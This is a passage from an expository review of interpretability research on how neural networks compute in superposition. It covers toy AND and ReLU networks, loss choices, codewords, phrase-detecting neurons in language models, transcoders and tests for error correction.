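In further tests with five training runs per setting, splitting helped most when there were few neurons relative to the number of clauses. With eight neurons, the benefit levelled off at about 16 clauses. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse if the split neurons had overlapping inputs, so the improvement did not come from the number of neurons alone.

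### Why the solutions differ

Giving each AND its own codeword suits Kong and colleagues' formulas, where every variable belongs to one clause, but not Newgas's all-pairs task, because every feature there belongs to 99 ANDs. If each codeword used 20 of the layer's 1,000 neurons, a feature would have to feed 99 codewords that together cover about 86 per cent of the layer, so its connections would be almost dense anyway.

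Adler and Shavit's construction makes the same distinction between light and heavy features. With 4,950 ANDs, a light feature can appear in at most about 8 of them. Each feature in Newgas's task appears in 99, so all of them are heavy and would get an input codeword. The trained layer does something similar, except that it uses negative weights instead of zeros.

The read-off weights matter just as much. In Newgas's layer, a neuron in class A for one pair is in class B1 for another, so it has to count in favour of one AND and against the other. This is possible because each AND has its own read-off vector. In a network with a single output, each neuron has the same output weight for all clauses. The network cannot sort its neurons into different classes for different clauses, so the neurons themselves have to separate true clauses from false ones.

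This also explains why only one of the tasks has a fallback. When each pair has its own output, the sum of the pair's two features is a useful estimate of their AND. In the other task, a weighted sum of all the variables in a formula does not indicate whether the active ones belong to the same clause.

Weight decay favours dense solutions in the all-pairs task. Newgas's networks kept the dense design even when they had as many neurons as ANDs, enough to compute each AND with its own neuron and no error. Weight decay usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. With one neuron per AND, this sum is at least about 20,000 for Newgas's network, excluding biases. For the dense design with three active features, it can be as low as about 6,000, regardless of the number of neurons. Since the dense design's error shrinks as the layer gets wider, the smaller penalty can eventually outweigh the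 remaining error.

In a network trained on a formula, an investigator can tell from the codewords which variables belong together. In Newgas's layer, any two features both have positive weights in about 56 per cent of the neurons, so the input weights look much the same for every pair. An investigator can tell which ANDs the network uses only from the read-offs. Newgas argues that dense solutions challenge the common strategy of explaining a behaviour by finding a small subset of a network's connections, because every neuron in this layer contributes a little to all 4,950 results.

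The choice of loss may also matter. Newgas minimised squared error, whereas *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained to minimise the fourth power of the error learned a sparse code over its neurons, though its task involved no ANDs.

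## A disputed case: one hundred ReLU functions from fifty neurons

In January 2025, a network trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with 50 ReLU neurons seemed to compute in superposition. Within months, researchers found that it probably did not. In July 2026, a version with a simpler task and a different loss did compute in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers reporting these findings.

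The task involves no ANDs, and each output depends on only one input, but the network must still compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. If each neuron handles only one input, the network can compute 50 of the functions perfectly but must ignore the other 50 inputs. This naive solution is the baseline that a network computing in superposition should beat.

### A loss that looked too good

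Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into components that each do one job. For the test, they needed a network whose jobs they already knew.

Each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The target for input i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network first writes the 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional vector. A residual connection carries this vector unchanged to the output, supplying the xᵢ terms. The 50 neurons take the same vector as input and add their results to it, so they must supply the 100 ReLU terms. Training minimises the mean squared error.

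The naive solution ignores half the inputs. An active input is positive half the time, and its square averages 1/3, so ignoring it gives an average loss of 1/6. Averaged over all inputs, the loss per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all the inputs similarly, with several neurons contributing to each function.

Braun and colleagues called this result "compressed computation" rather than superposition. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should, but could not determine whether it did.

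### The mixing matrix

The advantage came from a side effect of the random directions. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers xᵢ plus a little of every other active input, and the neurons have to cancel these extra amounts. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed that the network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons with the target

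ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed, and zeros on its diagonal. They call M the mixing matrix.

They then trained networks on this simpler version with different choices of M. Random symmetric matrices gave almost the same losses as the original embedding, and fully random ones gave a similar pattern. With M = 0, the trained networks no longer beat the naive solution. As they increased the size of M's entries from zero, the loss fell almost linearly at first and later rose.

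Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. They trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above.

Bhagat and colleagues also explained the doubt about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity level it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested every network at many levels and found two kinds of solution. Networks trained with inputs active at most about 5 per cent of the time spread each function over several neurons. Those trained with inputs active at least 20 per cent of the time mostly assigned one neuron to each of 50 inputs and added a constant offset to the remaining outputs.

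The critique's tests show that the original network's advantage depends on M, but not exactly how the trained weights use M. Bhagat and colleagues built weights directly from M that also beat the naive loss, but these weights did so over a narrower range of mixing strengths and were less sparse than the trained ones.

### Why sharing cannot win under squared error

A failed training run does not prove that no better solution exists. In this case, however, a short geometric argument does.

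Without mixing, the output is a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, one for each neuron, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. If input j is 1 and all others are 0, the target is the point at distance 1 along axis j. The squared distances from these 100 points to any 50-dimensional subspace add up to exactly 50, so the total squared error on these inputs is at least 50. The naive solution matches 50 of the points exactly and has a squared error of 1 on each of the others. A solution that treats all inputs alike has an average squared error of at least 1/2 on every point.

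Allowing several features to be active at once changes this very little. If each input is active with probability 0.02, the same argument shows that no layer of 50 neurons can have a mean squared error more than 0.75 per cent below the naive solution's. Sharing neurons will usually give a larger error than this limit, because when a positive and a negative input reach the same neuron, they partly cancel and some of the positive signal is lost.

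Mixing changes the limit, because it lengthens the target along some directions and shortens it along others. The network can then use its 50 neurons for the long directions and neglect the short ones. For a symmetric random M with entries of typical size q, the lowest possible loss on inputs with one active feature is roughly

(1 − 17q + 200q²)/12.

This is 0.083 without mixing and at first falls almost linearly as q increases. It reaches about 0.055 at q = 0.032, the strength in the original network, and rises again once q exceeds about 0.042. The formula reproduces the shape that Bhagat and colleagues measured. It also fits their finding that the trained neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M lengthens.

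Linda and Phil examined the same tie for storage alone in a forum post of July 2026. Linda had trained networks to hold more small circuits than they had hidden neurons. With noisy inputs, the networks used almost as few neurons per circuit as they could, although she had expected a compromise that kept more superposition. They calculated that placing three features at the corners of an equilateral triangle in two dimensions gives exactly the same squared error as giving two features a dimension each and the third none. A tetrahedron in three dimensions gives the same result. They suspected that every encoding ties in this way if it uses all the dimensions, has the best linear read-off and stores one active feature at a time. They had no proof they trusted, but a version of the subspace argument proves it.

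The limit applies only when the outputs are linear sums of the neurons and all errors count equally. Two kinds of network shared neurons under squared error without meeting both conditions. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues had a final ReLU that could remove interference, and Newgas weighted the errors so that the rare true ANDs counted as much as the many false ones.

### A few large errors or many small ones

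A comment in an online discussion of the critique suggested three changes that might make superposition worthwhile: more discrete targets, a loss that penalizes outlying errors more, or further computation steps that need many rough intermediate results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried a different loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They credit the idea to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original network's designers.

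They replaced the square of each error with its fourth power. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, 1, but their fourth powers sum to 1 and 0.01 respectively.

The table below applies this to an input with one active feature of value 1. The two solutions that treat all features alike differ only in how much they scale their outputs. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the limit on linear read-offs means that the unwanted values on the other outputs are, on average, at least a tenth the size of the wanted value. The table assumes that each is exactly a tenth the size.

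| | Naive solution | All alike, output 0.5 | All alike, output 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| error on the active feature's output | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| error on each of the other 99 outputs | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| sum of squared errors, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| sum of fourth powers, on average | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

A solution that treats all features alike can at best match the naive solution on squared error, but its error is about 90 times lower when measured by fourth powers. The fourth-power measure is also closer to the standard used for the AND constructions, which requires a small error on every output. The naive solution falls far short of that standard because half of its outputs never respond.

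### Training without the mixing term

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed both the residual connection and the random embedding. The remaining network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 linear outputs. The target is exactly ReLU(xᵢ). Each input is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average.

They first confirmed that squared error still produces the naive solution. They measured each output's error on inputs where its feature was positive, then divided the standard deviation of these 100 errors by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 1 if half of the errors are 0 and the rest are equal. It was 0.999 for the network trained with squared error.

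With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the coefficient was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network handled all 100 features about equally well. The coefficient differed by at most 0.003 between training runs. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing an exponent of 4. The two kinds of solution have almost the same minimum squared error, so even an exponent slightly above 2 favours the one that spreads its errors.

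Always outputting 0 would give a fourth-power loss 56 times that of the trained network, so the trained network does compute something. Equal errors alone would not show this, because a network that always outputs 0 has equal errors too. A network with random weights also had 56 times the trained loss. The naive solution had about 28 times the trained loss, and adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs reduced this only to 26 times.

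To check that the random embedding was harmless, they trained another network with the embedding but without the residual connection. It learned the same solution. The mixing in the original network therefore came from the residual connection passing the embedded inputs to the output, not from the embedding alone.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

Most of the trained input weights are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large weights on 5 to 7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

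When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword become active and the small negative weights keep the others at zero. Each neuron in the codeword has about an 18 per cent chance that another of its features is active at the same time, so on average one of the five or six neurons is disturbed and the others still carry the correct signal. When the feature is negative, the neurons in its codeword receive a negative input and output zero, as the target requires. The small negative weights then produce only a slight signal on the other neurons.

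The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to reversing the input matrix, so each feature is read mainly from the neurons in its own codeword.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the activations that one feature produced on its codeword and placing them on another feature's codeword of the same length. For every pair, the largest output then belonged to the second feature. This shows that the output weights identify features by which neurons are active, not by how active each one is. But the test covers only the output weights, and only one feature at a time.

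As a more demanding test, they rebuilt the network from the explanation. They kept the list of codewords and replaced the 10,000 trained weights with three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse at the output. With the best values, the loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

The particular codewords hardly matter either. A designed code gives every feature five neurons and every neuron the same number of features, with a search to make the overlaps small. With the same three-number recipe, its loss was 1.12 times the trained loss. Random codewords of five neurons, chosen without this search, gave 1.90 times the trained loss. So even an unoptimised version of the random sparse codes known from theory is far better here than the naive solution. The paper calls the resemblance to that theory suggestive,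 since the theory deals with ANDs of Boolean features.

### How much better than random?

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained their own networks on this task, with 50 to 400 neurons and usually twice as many features. They examined how well the features could be read linearly from the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. In networks trained to minimise squared error, even the best linear read-off had an average squared interference 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum. In networks trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, it was within 0.1 per cent of the minimum.

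This confirms how much the loss matters, but a loss close to the minimum was weak evidence of learning, because untrained random weights gave a loss within 2 per cent of it.

A stricter measure separated the two better. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before at least one can't be reliably identified with a weighted sum and a cut-off, in the worst case over all inputs. Every feature can be reliably identified as long as the number of active features is below the value in the table.

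| Neurons | Features | Trained, fourth power | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 200 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 400 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 800 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

With squared error, the value was close to 1 at every width. Training with fourth-power error gains one or two active features over random weights, but the ratio of the trained value to the random one falls from 1.42 to 1.18 as the network gets wider. The widest networks may need more training, since all the networks had the same 50,000 steps. When Borobia and colleagues kept random input weights fixed and trained only the output weights, the value did not improve, so the gain comes from the learned input weights.

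### Detecting which inputs are present

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found similar codewords in a network trained on a different task. The network receives a weighted sum of the vectors of a few items from a large vocabulary. It must assign the same probability to every item present, whatever its weight, and zero to all others. This is also a nonlinear function of each input, but it depends only on whether the item is present. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and output probabilities rather than squared error.

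Each item again has a codeword of neurons. The hidden layer reduces strong signals, so all neurons in the codewords of the items present end up with similar values. The network then scores every item by adding up the values on its codeword. Items that are present get the full score, and an absent item gets it only if the codewords of the present items completely cover its own.

Computer scientists call this method a Bloom filter, a compact way of recording which items are in a set. It never misses an item that is present, but it occasionally reports an absent item as present. If the present items cover half of the neurons, an absent item with a codeword of 20 neurons has about a one-in-a-million chance of being fully covered. Each additional neuron in the codeword halves this chance, as long as half of the neurons remain covered.

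Gibson's evidence includes the network's mistakes. On rare inputs, the network gave an absent item about as much probability as the true ones. In the case Gibson examined, the true items' codewords together covered every neuron in the absent item's codeword. Items with a single uncovered neuron received much less probability. The input and output weights also selected exactly the same neurons for each item.

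The fourth-power network has small errors on nearly every input, while Gibson's is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. Gibson's network ends with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and greatly enlarges the gaps between them, so slightly lower scores hardly matter. The limits on linear outputs therefore don't apply to it. Gibson stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

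### What the codewords leave unexplained

The fourth-power network outputs less than the full ReLU. When only one feature is active and positive, its output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope is almost the same for all 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference. An active feature also raises the outputs of inactive ones, and scaling everything down reduces those errors but makes the active output too small.

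The calculation behind the table of errors supports them. The best slope for fourth-power error is 0.82 if the unwanted outputs are equal in size, and 0.76 if they vary like draws from a normal distribution. For squared error, it would be 0.5.

A slope of 0.81 also means that the network has a higher squared error than the naive solution. On inputs with one positive feature, its total squared error must be at least 38 per cent higher on average. Its outputs may still be more useful, depending on what the next layer computes. A layer that has to identify which of the 100 inputs are clearly positive would do much better with this network, but one that adds up many outputs would also add up their small errors.

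The remaining difference between the three-number version and the trained network comes from both sets of weights.

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| trained codewords, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| trained codewords, two values | trained for these inputs | 1.06 |
| trained codewords, each weight fitted | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| fully trained | fully trained | 1.00 |

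The large input weights are not all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights for a code in which every neuron had the same number of features, the weights varied almost as much. They do not know what the rest of the variation does. The Bloom filter explanation of Gibson's network has similar gaps. The network's large weights also vary, and its probabilities are closer to equal than the explanation can account for.

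Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested other sizes in less detail. The coefficient of variation was 0.06 with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding. It was 0.20 with the original 100 features and 50 neurons but only a 50-dimensional embedding. They did not look for codewords in these networks, so they count the results only as signs of superposition. They also do not settle whether deeper networks would learn anything like the error-correction layers that theory requires when one shared computation feeds into the next.

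## Name pairs, facts and language models

There is a simple argument that language models compute in superposition whenever they recall facts about people. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it should continue with "basketball". Neither name is enough on its own (Michael Phelps, for example, was a swimmer), so some step has to compute the AND of the two. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons and, according to the argument, can recall more facts than that, so it would compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

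The model can't avoid this by attaching every fact about every Michael to the token "Michael". Sparse autoencoder results suggest that GPT-2's activation vector holds only about 30 to 100 active features at a time, so the model has to retrieve the relevant facts after it has seen the rest of the name. A January 2023 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread describes the naive alternative, a lookup table with one neuron for each memorised sequence, which would run out of neurons.

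### Do facts need ANDs?

A model may be able to recall some facts without computing an AND. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. For example, one contribution might favour everything connected with the Colosseum and another might favour all countries, so "Italy" gets the highest total. This works because the model only has to rank the right answer first, which is the weaker of the two standards for reading a feature.

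But sums can't handle every list of names. Suppose athletes AB and CD play basketball, while AD and CB swim. If each name only adds to or subtracts from the basketball score, at least one answer is wrong, for the same reason that a weighted sum with a cut-off can't compute an XOR. A model needs a nonlinear step when names cross in this way, or in longer loops.

Another objection is that a lookup table is a poor example of computation. If a network could use features in superposition only to look things up, we could describe a layer by its few thousand activations and ignore the features. The network with 557 rotations shows that shared neurons can do more, but it was built by hand rather than trained.

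The comparison with the number of neurons is also weaker than it seems, because weights store the facts. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, trained a small network to memorise a random table of bits. The network learned about 2 bits per parameter, and the solution was spread across all neurons. The best construction known for the task stores only 1.58 bits per parameter, so it is unclear how the trained network works. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, used a formula instead of training to set the weights of an MLP, the part of a language model's layer that contains the neurons. In a Hebbian memory, each fact adds a small contribution to the same weights. Their version stores facts at the highest rate that information theory permits, and works inside a language model's architecture. An MLP can therefore store facts this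 way, but a trained model may do it differently.

### Eight athletes and six neurons

Name pairs are easier to study in a toy network. The input is one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and the output says whether they belong to the same famous athlete. Of the 64 possible inputs, 8 are correct pairs and 56 are wrong.

Six ReLU neurons are enough, with each covering four athletes. Each neuron gives a weight of 1 to its athletes' first and last names and has a bias of −1. For example, one neuron covers Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It correctly outputs 1 for "Babe Ruth", but it also outputs 1 for "Peyton Ruth".

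The other neurons correct this mistake. Each athlete has a code of three binary digits. For each digit, one neuron covers the four athletes with a 1 and another covers the four with a 0, so three neurons cover each athlete. The network adds up the six outputs and subtracts 2.5, and a positive result means "famous". For a wrong pair, the number of active neurons equals the number of digits on which the two athletes' codes agree.

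| Input | Number of pairs | Active neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct pair | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| codes agree on two digits | 24 | 2 | −0.5 |
| codes agree on one digit | 24 | 1 | −1.5 |
| codes agree on no digit | 8 | 0 | −2.5 |

The network therefore gives the correct answer for all 64 inputs. It needs 2 log₂ n neurons for n athletes, or 12 for 64 athletes and 40 for about a million. The number of weights still grows faster than the number of athletes, because every neuron has a weight for every name.

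The design assumes that no two athletes share a name, so it would need changes to handle the Michaels in the original argument. If Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps are both on the list, "Michael" has to feed the neurons of both. If their codes differ in all three digits, "Michael" feeds all six neurons, and "Michael" followed by any last name counts as famous. If the codes differ in only one digit, only Jordan and Phelps pass. Adler and Shavit's construction has the same difficulty with features that appear in many ANDs.

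### Two neurons for any number of pairs

A six-neuron network trained on this task only partly used the shared-neuron mechanism. A couple of its neurons added evidence for famous pairs in the expected way. Other neurons worked in pairs to detect wrong combinations by subtraction.

Subtraction works by giving each first name a different positive score and its surname the negative of that score. For example, Babe gets +1 and Ruth −1, while Peyton gets +2 and Manning −2. The sum of the two scores in the input, t, is 0 for a correct pair and nonzero for any other, such as 1 for "Peyton Ruth". One neuron computes ReLU(t) and another computes ReLU(−t), and the pair is famous if both outputs are 0. So two neurons can recognise any number of pairs without superposition.

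Training also found this solution in networks with two leaky ReLUs, which let through a small part of a negative input. It did so reliably from suitable starting weights, but otherwise needed help to get past poor solutions. Randomly changing the weights by about 10 per cent reduced the accuracy, and further training restored it.

This weakens the counting argument considerably, since a network can recognise far more pairs than it has neurons without sharing neurons among separate ANDs. But the trick has limits:

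- It needs very precise weights. With a million pairs and scores spaced 1 apart, each score has to be accurate to better than one part in a million.
- Shared names cause errors. If Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan are all on the list, the scores that make these three pairs cancel also make "DeAndre Phelps" cancel.
- The two neurons output 0 for every famous athlete, so a later layer can't use them to find out which sport the athlete plays.

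A model that has to retrieve the sport therefore needs something more like the codewords of the six-neuron design.

### "Social security" in three neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reported the first evidence of such codes in real language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", whose words mean something different when they appear apart. A suitable neuron had to respond to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations.

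Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Several such neurons together can identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to phrases with only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to other text, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three, like a read-off from a codeword, separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens.

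Two-token phrases are an especially easy case for shared neurons because they interfere little with each other. Each position in a text has one current token and one previous token, so only one of the billions of possible phrases can be present there.

The result is good evidence that the model represents the conjunction, because a neuron that simply added up signals for "social" and "security" would also respond to each word alone. It is weaker evidence that these neurons compute the conjunction, because attention, which moves information between tokens, could have combined the two words before the neurons received them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. This supports shared computation, because their idealised model of shared phrase detection predicts the same pattern.

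The evidence on phrase neurons comes from activations and weights, so it does not establish whether later layers use the three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing gives limited insight into causes. Their interventions concerned neurons that respond to a single kind of context. Setting one French-text neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, while one neuron in the largest model made a difference of only 0.2 per cent.

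They also give an alternative explanation for any feature that needs several neurons. A model may represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe using those three neurons would then work well even though each neuron has a single meaning. This explanation doesn't fit "social security" well, because the neurons for that phrase also respond to unrelated phrases.

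### Fifteen hundred phrases in newer models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) extended the phrase test to 1,500 phrases and newer models, and compared neurons with the units of transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one feature.

The table gives results for the first layer of each model. The score is the probability that a random example with the phrase gets a higher value than a random example without it. The last column shows how often the phrase appears in the text that most strongly activates the chosen unit, which comes from the best of the first six layers.

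| Model and units | Score, one unit | Score, eight units | Phrase in top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.99 | 1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, expert neurons | 0.90 | 0.98 | 20.1% |

The high scores for eight neurons are weak evidence of conjunctions. Half of the examples without the phrase contain only its first word, and the other half only its second. A neuron that responds only to the second word would score 0.75. Two neurons, one for each word, could reach a perfect score, because the sum of two features is highest when both are present.

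The last column is hard to interpret. None of the neurons chosen for the phrases in Gemma 3 4B has its phrase in its top example. We would expect this if phrases share neurons. The three "social security" neurons in Pythia would probably also lack their phrase in their top examples, since other text can activate them more strongly. But we would see the same result in Gemma if the layer did not compute the phrases at all.

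The transcoder units seem to be clear phrase detectors, but each reads the layer's input and has its own threshold, so if the input contains signals for both words, the unit can compute the AND even if the model doesn't. The results also depend on the training method. Another transcoder for Qwen had about the same score, but only 2.6 per cent of its chosen units had the phrase in their top example. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

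In Gemma 4 26B-A4B (the last row), many more phrases seem to have a neuron that responds to them above all else, perhaps because neurons are less scarce. The model has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Most of them are divided among "experts", only a few of which are active for each token.

### The athletes' sports in a real model

In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how language models recall facts. They chose the narrow task of recalling which sports athletes play, and isolated five successive MLP layers of a pretrained language model. These layers take the sum of the name's tokens as input and produce a vector from which the sport can be read linearly. This reduced model was 86 per cent accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

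The reduced model is useful for finding ANDs because its input is a plain sum, so any AND of the names has to arise within the five layers. Nanda and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations but considered their ambitious goal of fully explaining how the layers work mostly a failure. Cutting the connections between the layers damaged the result, so the layers do not simply repeat the same lookup in parallel.

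The model clearly represents the sport and uses it to answer. The investigation did not identify codewords for individual athletes. Some of the accuracy could come from sums, in cases where one of the names alone indicates the right sport.

### Do later layers have dedicated neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main result suggests a different arrangement in later layers. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found many units whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. These units account for about half of transcoder activity in the later layers of most of these models.

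These units also seem to be the most faithful part of the transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they matched the layer's response to small input changes as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3. The remaining units reached only 0.05, and most of them did not reappear when training started from different random weights. In a transcoder with a million units, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 we get by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

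Interventions suggest that single neurons matter in at least one task. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron-like units involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes something similar for grammar. When a model chooses between singular and plural verbs, middle-layer neurons typically respond to whether the noun is singular or plural, while neurons in very late layers respond to the form of the verb.

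The alternative to shared-neuron computation is that many important steps use neurons with one main meaning. This explanation best fits a neuron's strongest activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski included weaker activations, the neurons became noticeably harder to interpret than transcoder units.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a possible exception. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, and each also has other meanings. Transcoder units for "red" combine two to four neurons. When such a unit is active, a neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its activations on unrelated inputs. This looks like a small codeword, but "red" is not known to be a conjunction, and they leave open what their results imply for computation in superposition.

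Shared neurons can also reflect shared meaning. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) treats features as groups of neurons and finds that related features, such as several about music, have neurons in common. In interventions, a general feature's effects covered those of its more specific versions much better than unrelated features' effects did, so the model does respond to these groups. But the theoretical constructions assign neurons without regard to meaning, so overlap between related features is not evidence of those constructions and may only mean that the features are built from common parts.

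### Interference in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show which features a model uses. Their nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder units and the possible outputs (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The strength of a connection is the first unit's activation multiplied by a weight, which depends on how well that unit's output direction matches the second unit's input direction.

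Superposition makes these weights unreliable. Feature directions overlap, so two units can have a nonzero weight between them even if the connection serves no function in the model. In 2025, Olah and colleagues proposed calling such connections "interference weights" and built a toy model that contains them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses this model to compare ways of filtering them out. Removing some of the weights with the best method lowered the loss below the complete model's, so part of the interference was harmful.

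Removing weak connections from an attribution graph makes it easier to read, but may remove computation done by shared neurons along with the interference. A result computed by many shared neurons would be the sum of many small contributions, and interference is also made up of many small contributions.

How much two features interfere depends on how the data activate them as well as on how much their directions overlap. Two features with a large overlap do no harm if they never occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure of interference that accounts for these activations, and applies it to sparse autoencoders for language models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that interference can be useful when features are correlated, because it then strengthens the correct signal. In small networks with few dimensions, weight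 decay favoured arrangements that use interference this way. Overlapping directions in a language model therefore don't prove that the model has to filter out noise.

### Plateaus and error correction

Hänni and colleagues showed that deep networks can compute in superposition if they correct errors between steps. If language models do this, small disturbances to their activations should have little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this in GPT-2 in 2024. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) summarises their two findings: activations from real text sat on "plateaus", where small changes hardly affected later layers, and smaller changes were enough to affect the output when they were towards the activations of another real text than when they were in random directions.

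The same paper also made artificial activations by adding up feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, but these had no comparable plateaus. If the model corrects errors feature by feature, a sum of true features should be as stable as a real activation. Either the autoencoder's directions are not the model's features, or the plateaus have another cause.

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a more specific test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They reasoned that error correction must suppress general noise but let real features through, so a change along one feature direction should have more effect than an equally large change spread over two. They used 33 directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and individual languages, each calculated from pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept. They changed an early layer's activations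 along pairs of these directions and measured how large each change had to be before a late layer responded strongly.

An exponent p describes the result. It is 2 if only the overall size of a change matters, and infinite if each direction has its own independent threshold. The median p was 2.3 for the concept directions and close to 2 for several kinds of control, including differences between random texts. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six language models tested.

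The effect is small. When two directions are equally sensitive, p = 2.3 means that an even mixture of the two has to be about 5 per cent larger than a change along one of them to have the same impact. With independent thresholds, it would have to be 41 per cent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions hide part of the effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and tilting the directions moderately away from the true features reduced p to between 2.3 and 2.6.

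Single directions could also have more effect than mixtures if each concept had its own neuron with a threshold, and 33 concepts are far fewer than the model has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other explanations for the plateaus. The model may have learned to be generally robust to small changes, or it may return disturbed activations to the curved region where activations from real text lie. They also searched for features by looking for directions with high exponents, but in preliminary tests, the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.
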